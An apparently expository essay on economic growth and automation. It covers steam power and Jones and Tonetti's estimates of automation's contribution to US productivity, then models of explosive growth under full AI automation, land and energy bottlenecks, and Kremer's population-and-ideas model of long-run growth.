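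Economists estimate how much an input adds to growth by multiplying its share of income by its own growth rate. An input with a small share can therefore expand very quickly for decades and hardly change the growth of the whole economy. Suppose, for illustration, that the owners of steam engines received 2% of national income and that engine capacity grew by 8% a year, which doubles it every nine years. Steam would then have added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth. For steam to add a full point at the same rate of expansion, the owners would have had to receive 12.5% of national income.

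Part of the reason is that new engines competed with water wheels and horses that already did the same work, so a mill that switched gained only the difference in cost. Jones and Tonetti show more generally that if machines improve smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because firms switch when labor and the machine cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving when the workers it replaced would not have improved.

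Weak links, the tasks that engines could not do, also limited the gains from cheap power. Suppose that heavy muscle work had accounted for a quarter of all income, and that engines made it free and unlimited. With a σ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a one-time rise in output of 13%, not counting what the freed workers went on to produce. Spread over seventy years, this is less than 0.2% a year.

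An engine could turn a thousand spindles, but someone still had to notice broken threads and join them. Once power was plentiful, manual labor and attention became the scarce inputs, and mills hired more people to supply them.

Steam is therefore good evidence that an economy can make one human ability accumulable without explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if all human abilities became accumulable at once, because the abilities that engines could not replace limited growth in the steam economy.

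### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation contributed to American growth after 1950. Because the switch from labor to machines adds nothing at the moment it happens, one correct answer to their question is zero. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. A company like Apple adds little in its first year, but if everything it ever did counts as the contribution of a new firm, the answer is very large. They therefore count the improvement of machines after the switch as well, and write growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as

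TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × productivity gap.

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from all other sources, such as better products. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In this equation, automation keeps capital's share from falling, so the rapid improvement of machines continues to add to growth.

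Jones and Tonetti take TFP growth and income shares from the national accounts. To find the baseline, they start with the 2.3% annual growth in labor's effectiveness in private business and subtract the part that comes from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. That part is the automation rate of 1.7% divided by 1−σ, or about 2.4%, which leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year. With TFP growth of 1.2% and a capital share of 0.35, the productivity gap has to be 3.6 percentage points a year.

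A baseline near zero means that people hardly improved at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because the TFP figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling, and because a college graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

To measure automation's importance, they then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in some early year. Machines still improve, but only at the tasks they already did. Because the tasks are complements, machines earn a smaller share of income as they improve. In private business, capital's share falls from about a third in 1950 to practically zero in 2023, so the rapid progress of machines no longer affects much of the economy. TFP growth falls by 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87% of the total. TFP would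 have risen by about 12% over the 73 years, instead of about 2.4-fold.

The table gives the results for each sector. The calculation stops automation in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the other four.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Share of remaining human tasks automated per year | Productivity gap (points per year) | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
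| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

Jones and Tonetti describe the gaps and the losses as lower bounds. The figure for private business is much higher than the others mainly because the calculation stops automation 37 years earlier than in most of them, giving the loss more time to build up. Agriculture loses less because capital already earned a large share of farm income, and that share had further to fall before machines stopped contributing much to growth. In computers and electronics, about 9 points of the 12.8% are in the baseline, so most of the growth would have happened anyway. Its most likely source is better products, since electronics workers probably didn't improve that fast.

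If these estimates are roughly right, they help explain the steady 2% growth. Improvements in machines counted for less and less as long as the machines stayed at the same tasks, so to sustain growth, firms had to keep finding new tasks for them. Automation would then have been one of the main causes of American growth for seventy years without speeding it up, because each year it removed only a small part of the remaining human work.

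### How far to trust the 87%

The calculation depends heavily on the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti estimated with a language model. They had considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks that were essential to each sector, that people could in principle do, and that already existed in 1950. They then asked it to estimate the percentage of each task done by machines in a series of years, and averaged the answers with equal weight for every task. The March 2026 draft gives no margin of error, but Jones and Tonetti plan to obtain one by refining the instructions and repeating the exercise many times.

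Jones and Tonetti also show how the results for private business change with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Baseline (% per year) | Productivity gap (points per year) | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main case) | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

A lower σ weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. At a σ of 0.5, the loss is larger than all of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen without further automation. People or the other sources of productivity would have been getting worse by almost 1% a year, which is hard to believe. If the automation rate is right, this is evidence against a σ as high as 0.5.

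Halving the automation rate weakens the evidence much more. The baseline rises to 1.1% a year and accounts for nearly all of TFP growth, while the gap between machines and people almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in this case, but capital's share of income was never much above 0.4, so a gap of 0.1 points could account for only a few hundredths of a point of growth a year. The true loss might be larger, since the method produces lower bounds, but the data would no longer show that automation mattered much.

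The measured rate may be too high, because the list contains only tasks that existed in 1950 and leaves out later work, much of which people do. Typing counts as automated because word processors replaced typing pools, but the work of keeping the computers running may not be on the list. Machines probably do less than 81% of all the tasks in today's economy. Jones and Tonetti could reply that computer maintenance is part of a newer procedure for an old task, and that the model should have counted it when estimating how far that task was automated. The published method is not enough to establish whether the model did so consistently for industries across seventy years.

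The estimate also assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor, on average, as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Chess and long calculations are laborious for people but easy for computers, while walking across a cluttered room is easy for people but hard for machines. The early cotton industry fits the assumption well, because hand spinning occupied a very large number of women before it was mechanized. If firms often automated tasks that needed little labor, the baseline could be higher than the estimates allow and the contribution of automation smaller.

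Stopping automation in 1950 is also an artificial experiment, because the calculation assumes that machines and people would have improved at the same rates as they actually did. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors would have changed what they worked on in a real economy that could not automate new tasks. Inventors might have put more effort into helping people do the remaining tasks, which would make the true loss smaller than the calculated one.

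The results have also changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labor and other productivity combined. In the March version, it grew at least 3 points a year faster than labor productivity. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives the paper's σ as 0.2 instead of 0.3. With the March draft's other inputs, a σ of 0.2 would put the loss between 57% and 87%.

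Jones and Tonetti's general finding looks more secure than their estimate of how much growth since 1950 depended on new automation. Machines improved faster than people at particular tasks in almost every case they tried, and firms gave machines more tasks over time. The exception is software and publishing, where people improve faster than machines if the automation rate is halved. The growth estimate remains uncertain, mostly because the automation rate is uncertain.

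### The shrinking share of income that goes to computers

Jones and Tonetti use Bureau of Labor Statistics data, rather than a language model's estimates, to track the share of private-business income that pays for the use of information-technology equipment. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though firms put computers into almost every kind of work over the same quarter-century.

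Since the 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold, so firms use vastly more computing. But its price has fallen so steeply that since 2000 their total spending on it has grown more slowly than the economy. Computing's share of income has therefore fallen, as happens when σ is below 1 and an input becomes plentiful relative to others.

The falling share also limits how much further investment in computers can add to output. Doubling the stock of computers raises output by roughly 3% when the share is 4.3%, and by roughly 2% when it is 3.0%. If the share keeps falling, each doubling will add less than the one before. Firms can increase computing faster than almost any other input, but so far this has made computing less of a constraint without making it a larger part of the economy.

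The measure covers equipment but not software, and the underlying figures date from December 2024. Capital as a whole earned a larger share of income in 2023 than in 2000, so something other than computer hardware raised that share. Some of the increase may be profit that firms earn because they face little competition. The calculations assume perfect competition, so they would wrongly count such profit as a return on machines.

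The share can also rise, as it did in the late 1990s. In the task model, this happens when firms hand tasks to computers faster than the price of computing falls. AI could make the share rise again by letting computers do work that has always required people. As computing becomes plentiful, it loses value only because firms need people to do what computers cannot, such as deciding which matrix to invert.

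## What do growth models predict if machines can do all human work?

In the simplest growth model of a fully automated economy, investment alone can sustain growth forever, but only at about today's rate. Explosive growth also requires machine workers to be cheap to add. New ideas can then make growth accelerate.

### Output in proportion to capital

An economy in which machines do everything can double its machines and put twice as many on every task. Output then doubles too, however many machines there already are. Output equals A × K, where K covers all capital, including the machines that do what workers used to do, and A is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. Investment adds s × A × K to the capital stock each year, where s is the saving rate, and wear and tear removes a fraction δ of it. Capital and output therefore both grow at the rate

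g = s × A − δ.

Rich economies have about three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, is about one third. If people save 25% of output, they add 8.3% to the capital stock each year. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, growth is 3.3% a year. The world economy already grows at about that rate.

In Solow's model, the same economy would slow down until it grew no faster than its workforce, unless technology improved. With full automation, it keeps growing at 3.3% even without new technology or workers. To grow at 30%, it would have to either invest 105% of its output, which is impossible, or produce $1.40 a year from each dollar of capital instead of 33 cents.

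Technical progress could raise A that far, but slowly. If A improved by 1.3% a year, economic growth would reach 11% a year after 50 years and 30% after about 110 years.

### Why an elasticity above 1 is a different condition

Growth models can also remove the labor bottleneck by assuming an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) above 1. Davidson explains that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can then make up for the loss of any worker. Full automation also requires that the machines cost no more than the worker.

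Suppose that σ is 2 and that capital starts with 35% of income. As people add machines, the yearly output from a dollar of capital falls from 33 cents toward a floor of about 4 cents. At that floor, saving a quarter of output would pay for new machines worth only 1% of the capital stock each year, while 5% of the stock wears out, so growth stops without technical progress.

Conversely, full automation does not require tasks to be good substitutes for one another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write output as

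Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where β is the share of tasks that machines do and ρ is (σ−1)/σ, with σ here measured between tasks. When tasks are complements, ρ is negative. Setting β to 1 removes the labor term and leaves Y = A × K, whatever the value of σ. Even if tasks are strict complements, an economy that can add machines to all of them at once has no weak link.

The low historical estimates of σ, such as 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labor, come from economies in which people still did essential tasks, so they don't rule out explosive growth under full automation. They also aren't evidence that β will reach 1.

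### Hanson's falling computer prices

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives an early estimate of how fast a fully automated economy might grow. Hanson uses a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.25 on labor, 0.5 on ordinary capital and 0.02 on computers. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. He chose diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. In the model, population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous rate of decline of about 35% a year.

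As long as computers only help people, growth in percent per year is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3.

Once computers are cheap enough to replace people in any job, the exponent on labor moves to computers, and growth becomes

(1 + 0.27 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45.

The economy then doubles every 18 months. Cheaper computers lower the cost of 27% of the inputs instead of 2%. The denominator is also smaller, because people can invest extra output in labor as well as in machines.

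Almost all of the acceleration depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate as before machines replaced people. If the price halved every two and a half years instead of every two, growth would be about 37%. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, and lowers general technical progress to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time falls to less than six months.

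Wages in Hanson's model fall as fast as computer prices, because an employer can always buy a machine instead. People as a group could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, including the machines. Hanson assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that machines never wear out, and both assumptions make growth faster.

He knew that 45% growth would seem absurd, and defended it with a projection he had made in 1998 from the long-run history of world output. Its median forecast was that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one to two years. That date has passed, and world growth is still near 3%. This counts against the projection but not against the model, which gives no date and applies only after machines can do people's jobs cheaply.

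### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that computers stay at the same price and calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to reach 30%. In their model, people and AI workers do the same work. Labor has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3. They set the productivity level to match the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers used $70 trillion of capital to produce $20 trillion of output. Investors put 70% of their money into AI workers and 30% into equipment, the split that gives the fastest long-run growth. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy then grows at

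g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7,

where c is the cost in dollars of one AI worker. For growth of at least 30%, c can be at most 150,000 × s^(10/7).

If an AI worker costs $15,000, 30% annual growth requires a saving rate of 20%. Each AI worker gets about $6,400 of equipment, compared with $390,000 for an American worker in 2019, and produces about $32,000 a year instead of $111,000. But the AI worker and its equipment together cost only $21,400, so each dollar invested produces about $1.50 a year, and saving a fifth of that gives 30% growth. In the formula from the first model, A rises from about 0.3 to 1.5.

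Growth could be even faster at the start, because the first AI workers could use existing equipment. But pay would fall from about $78,000 a year to $23,000 as AI workers multiply, since in this model people earn whatever an AI worker adds to output.

The $15,000 figure relies on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put at about 10^15 operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu combine this with the 2023 price of Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and could do up to 4 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40% use, one chip could run 1.6 AI workers, or about $19,000 of chips per worker. They get $15,000 by spreading the cost of the chip and its electricity over three years of work, although the model uses the full up-front cost. At $19,000, the necessary saving rate is 23%.

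Chips have become cheaper since. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computing halves every two and a half years. At that rate, $15,000 would fall to about $6,500 in three years. The lower figure is an extrapolation, not a market price, and strong demand for AI chips may have kept prices higher. The table shows the saving rate that 30% growth requires under different assumptions.

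| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 chip price | $15,000 | 20% |
| Price three years later, on trend | $6,500 | 11% |
| 2023 price, brain does ten times as much computing | $150,000 | 100% |
| Trend price, brain does ten times as much computing | $65,000 | 56% |
| 2023 price, plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |
| Trend price, plus a $100,000 robot | $106,500 | 79% |

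The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more than the price of chips. With Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 operations per second, explosive growth is impossible at 2023 prices and unlikely if prices follow their trend. Using either figure also requires assuming that AI software will do as much useful work per operation as the brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that it might do more, because developers can copy their best system as often as they like and spread the cost of training it over all the copies, and because software could keep improving past the human level.

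They leave robots out of the calculation but mention that an industrial spot-welding robot cost around $100,000. An AI worker that needed one would be far too expensive unless mass production made robots much cheaper. The case for explosive growth is therefore much stronger for desk work than for physical work.

Wear and tear also raises the saving rate an economy needs. Suppose AI workers and equipment lose 30% of their value each year, which for chips roughly matches a three-year life. If an AI worker costs $15,000, the economy has to save 40% of its income. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that East Asian countries have saved that much. At the trend price of $6,500, a saving rate of 22% is enough.

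### Who saves, and who consumes

A fixed saving rate does not account for how automation changes who receives income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models AI workers as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be built and added to by its owners like machines. Human workers save part of their wages, which helps pay for automation that may reduce those wages. The economy reaches "breakaway" when savings from capital and artificial labor income can pay for further automation without any savings from wages.

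Suppose owners save 30% of their income and workers save 10%. If workers receive two thirds of all income, the economy saves about 17%, and AI workers can cost at most $11,600 in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. If nearly all income went to owners, the economy would save about 30%, and the limit would rise to $26,900. Edhan and Hellman show that shifting income to owners can help an economy sustain automation even when the extra automation itself lowers output. They do not estimate how fast such an economy would grow.

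People also have to want the extra output. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that humans remain the final consumers in these models, and that even a rich person with a garage full of cars has only 24 hours a day to use them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if output excludes what AI workers use for themselves, growth has to come from higher consumption per person, which may be difficult without new kinds of goods. But they argue that raising everyone in a country to the standard of living of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. At 30% annual growth, output rises a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so this reply supports a burst of explosive growth more than a lasting one.

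### Adding ideas

In the models so far, doubling all the inputs at most doubles output. If ideas grow too, output can more than double, because every factory can use the same design at once. If machines can do both research and ordinary work, an economy can also use its extra output to find ideas faster.

Suppose output rises by 10%, and the economy keeps spending the same shares of it on capital and on research. It then has 10% more machines, including AI workers, and does 10% more research. New ideas get harder to find as technology improves, so 10% more research raises technology by less than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors (2020), in which technology eventually rises by about 0.32% for each 1% of extra research. The extra machines raise output by 10% and the better technology raises it by another 3.2%, so the total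 increase is larger than the initial 10%. The economy can then invest this larger increase, and growth speeds up.

Some inputs, such as land, may not grow with investment, so doubling the machines might less than double output. Write d for the percentage by which output rises when all the accumulable physical inputs rise by 1%. Growth accelerates if

d + 0.32 > 1,

that is, if d is above 0.68. In today's economy investment can multiply capital but not workers, so d is about 0.35. Even if extra output bought research as easily as machines, the total would be only about two thirds. With full automation d would be close to 1, unless fixed inputs matter a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.68 much lower than existing estimates of returns to scale.

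### When the equation reaches infinity

With increasing returns, growth follows the hyperbolic equation

dY/dt = a × Y^c,

with c above 1. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is a × Y^(c−1), which rises with output. Solving the equation shows that Y^(1−c) falls by the same amount each year. When it reaches zero, output is infinite. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, this takes

1 / ((c−1) × g₀)

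years. With c at 2 and starting growth of 2%, the answer is 50 years, as in the hyperbolic economy described earlier.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, c is much lower than 2. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which they make discoveries, c − 1 equals (0.32 + d − 1)/(0.32 + d). When d is 1, c is about 1.24. The table shows how long the economy would then take to reach 30% growth and how much larger it would be by that time.

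| Starting growth rate | Years until output is infinite | Years until growth reaches 30% | Output by then, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 138 | 124 | 13,000 |
| 10% | 41 | 28 | 93 |
| 20% | 21 | 7 | 5 |

Increasing returns thus make growth accelerate, but slowly. An economy that started at today's growth rate would take more than a century to reach explosive growth, and by then it would be thousands of times larger. The ideas argument matters within a few decades only if cheap AI workers have already raised growth to 10% or more.

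Passing the threshold for d does not make growth explosive soon either. If d is 0.7, just above the threshold of 0.68, and growth starts at 3% a year, the equation gives infinite growth only after about 1,700 years. In this part of their argument, Erdil and Besiroglu count any growth that becomes infinite at a finite date as explosive, which is a much weaker condition than growth of 30% a year.

The date of infinite output indicates roughly when something the model leaves out must have begun to limit growth, and is not a forecast. It is also very sensitive to assumptions. Lowering d from 1 to 0.9 moves it from 138 years to 185, although both values imply accelerating growth.

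### How machines might come to do every task

All these calculations start after machines have taken over, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the period before that. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity, and advances in computing let machines do increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is no limit and enough work is very complex, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever. Wages may also fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital.

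*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which progress depends on data. Each time the economy does a task, it produces data that firms can use to train AI to do the task better, and data never wears out. The paper first holds capital constant. If tasks are complements, the economy keeps needing the tasks that machines do badly, so it keeps producing data on them until machines can take over nearly all of them. Weak links, which protect workers in a model where technology is fixed, here lead to full automation and stagnant wages. If tasks are close enough substitutes, and extra data soon becomes less useful, firms concentrate their machines on a few tasks with plenty of data and people keep the rest.

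In the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the last. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between year 10 and year 20 but would not halve again until year 40.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, when people can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements and machines wear out quickly. This happens because machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task and machines keep taking over more tasks. Labor and capital as a whole need not be substitutes at any point before then.

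Both models therefore depend on an assumption about whether machines will be able to do every human task. Farboodi and colleagues assume that machines with enough data can replace people in any task, whereas Korinek and Suh allow for either case. Neither model can be used to determine whether full automation will happen.

### The knife-edge objection

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that diminishing returns come back if the exponent on accumulable inputs is slightly under 1. Without new ideas, that would keep fast growth from lasting forever, but the economy could still grow very fast for a decade or two. Suppose the exponent is 0.9, there are no new ideas, and capital doesn't wear out. An economy that starts at 30% annual growth would slow down as capital accumulates, but after 18 years it would have a hundred times as much capital and still be growing at about 19% a year.

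The objection has more force against precise predictions. Hanson tried a version of his model in which technology and computers improve with experience. When he moved a tiny part of the work from people to machines, by lowering the exponent on labor from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model no longer had a steady growth rate. A model this sensitive can show that rapid growth is possible, but the growth rates it produces are of little use as predictions.

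The threshold is as low as 0.68 because the returns to research are estimated at 0.32, an estimate that the Foundation for American Innovation also disputes. It expects these returns to trend toward zero without a major technological breakthrough. If they fell to 0.1, d would have to be above 0.9, and if they fell to zero, above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that their calculation with cheap AI workers includes no new ideas. That is a good reply for the first decades, but without returns to research, growth would no longer accelerate.

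The commentary also cites Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant labor has kept the value of an extra worker very low. This shows the effect of adding workers while other inputs stay scarce. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investors buy equipment for every new AI worker, so the same problem arises only if some other input is fixed.

Another criticism is that increasing returns in one firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows will eventually sell all the pizza people want, and an idea for making pizza may not help in making hamburgers. In some growth models, new products spread research more thinly, which keeps growth steady. In one such model, from Pietro Peretto in 2020, new firms absorb the increasing returns. Davidson finds this model implausible because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than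 the population, while in many industries a few large firms have become more dominant. He still takes it as a sign that a similar mechanism might keep growth steady.

### Land, energy and construction time

Once investment can multiply labor, another input, such as the time it takes to build things, could become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu test this by adding a delay between saving and investment. In an economy that would otherwise grow at 30%, an average delay of 3.3 years reduces growth to 18.5%. They think a delay of a few years is likely, and consider its effect small compared with their uncertainty about costs. But to grow at 30% with a 3.3-year delay, the economy would have to be capable of 60% growth without it. At a saving rate of 20%, that would require AI workers to cost at most about $5,600 each.

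China has been cited as a precedent for 30% annual growth. Its economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, half the 30% rate. AI could help with the construction needed to grow faster. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology, whereas the world economy as a whole would have no richer economy to copy.

A shortage of available energy would not stop growth soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. The difficulty is building the equipment to turn it into power. An H100 uses 700 watts, so an AI worker would need about 440 watts, and a billion AI workers would need about as much electricity as the United States uses on average. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million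 AI workers.

Land is scarcer. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before all farmland and forest were used up. At 30% growth a year, that would take 16 years. An economy that started at 3% growth and relied on new ideas to accelerate would reach only about 8% before it ran out of land.

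Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the start of agriculture, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, when the link between output and population ended. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They judge the real chance to be lower, between 10% and 33%, because investment can already multiply most inputs and cheap AI workers could bring fast growth for a while anyway. Davidson includes other obstacles, such as regulation and the time experiments take, and thinks the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth is less than one half.

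These estimates depend heavily on how well other inputs can replace land. Suppose land earns 10% of income and everything else is accumulable. If σ between land and the other inputs is 1, d is 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.68. If σ is 0.5, land limits growth as labor does now. Output can then never exceed ten times its starting level, no matter how many AI workers the economy builds.

In Crafts's figures, British landowners' share of national income fell from about 22% in 1770 to 9% in 1860, while the economy grew several times larger. If land had been hard to replace and had not become more productive, land's share of income would have risen. But Britain could import food and raw materials grown on other countries' land, which the world as a whole cannot do.

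## Has the supply of labor ever grown along with output?

The number of workers has risen with output in two settings. For most of history, bigger harvests let more children survive, so higher output led to a larger population. In the East Asian countries that industrialized after the Second World War, employers who invested could hire workers from farms at wages that rose slowly at first. Growth sped up over thousands of years in the first setting and reached as much as 10% a year in the second. Technology also improved in both, so the effect of labor is hard to isolate.

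### More food, more people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled the first setting. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. Output per person is A × p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows because each person has less land to work. Kremer assumes that population grows when output per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough therefore makes people richer only until population growth brings output per person back to that level. If land earns a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

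Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the Malthusian assumption that population grows with output by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes.

Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many people there are. Everybody can use an invention, so twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast:

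growth rate of A = g × p,

where g is research productivity per person. Together the two assumptions give

growth rate of p = g × p / (1−α).

The population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. Extra workers alone could not have caused this, because with α at two thirds, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%. Growth accelerates because a larger population also finds ideas faster.

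To test the model, Kremer compared world population with its subsequent growth over 37 intervals between one million BC and 1990. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people, and close to zero when the population was very small, as the model predicts. The table compares actual growth with growth of 0.524% a year per billion people.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.524% per billion |
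|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| Year 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a similar equation and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. The population has since passed eight billion. At that size Kremer's line gives growth of more than 4% a year, but actual growth is below 1%.

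Population and technology might also have accelerated because each discovery made the next one easier, regardless of how many people there were. Kremer calculates that for this to match the historical data, technology would have had to grow eight times as fast each time its level doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up. The process could have changed recently, but he finds that less plausible than a model in which research requires people.

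### Regions that the rising sea cut off

At the end of the last Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Kremer uses this as a natural experiment. If the regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have pulled ahead by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

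The larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If chance had determined the order of the four inhabited regions, it would have matched the order of their land areas one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the probability is one in 120.

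Kremer also used the model to predict how densely people would live in each region, after choosing g to fit the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

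The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six. Kremer suggests several reasons, including an underestimate of the starting population, but he accepts that the model may be wrong.

The odds of one in 24 also overstate the evidence, because land area can affect technology other than through the number of inventors. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more domesticable plants and animals than Australia, which might explain its earlier farming. The gap between Australia and Tasmania is harder to explain that way, since neither had farming. Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill, as one might expect in a population of a few thousand.

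### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because richer families began having fewer children around 1880. Higher output still paid for more machines and more research, but it no longer produced more people. Kremer puts growth in income per person in the leading countries at 0.5% a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2% at the end. After about 1900 it stayed near 2%.

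Kremer's model predicts a break of this kind. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so income per person starts to rise. Once income is high enough, families have fewer children and population growth slows. Even if families had stayed large, the speed of human reproduction would have limited the feedback.

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, favors semi-endogenous growth theory, in which long-run growth comes from new ideas, and ideas come from a growing number of researchers. Growth accelerates while higher output makes the number of researchers grow faster, and stays constant if that number grows at a constant rate. Davidson gives a probability of about 75% that theories of this type explain recent growth. These theories imply that growth will slow this century as population growth slows, unless something other than people can do research.

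New ideas may instead have become so hard to find that growth would have stopped accelerating anyway. Davidson checked this in several growth models. In these models, growth keeps accelerating if population keeps responding to output, even with the diminishing returns to research that economists have measured. With the fall in family size, growth stops accelerating even if ideas are much easier to find. If the models are right, the change in family size is enough to explain why growth stopped accelerating, but these results don't test the models themselves.

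The timing only partly fits Davidson's explanation. The growth rate of world population kept rising until the 1960s, more than doubling after 1900, while income growth in the leading countries leveled off. If people everywhere had contributed equally to new technology, technological growth should have kept accelerating for another sixty years. The explanation therefore works best if most inventions came from the countries where families were already shrinking.

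### How good are the ancient numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind this history and found very little support for a long trend of accelerating growth. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Kremer's appendix lists other population estimates, which show how uncertain the figures are. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. For the beginning of the first century, the estimates range from 133 million to 300 million.

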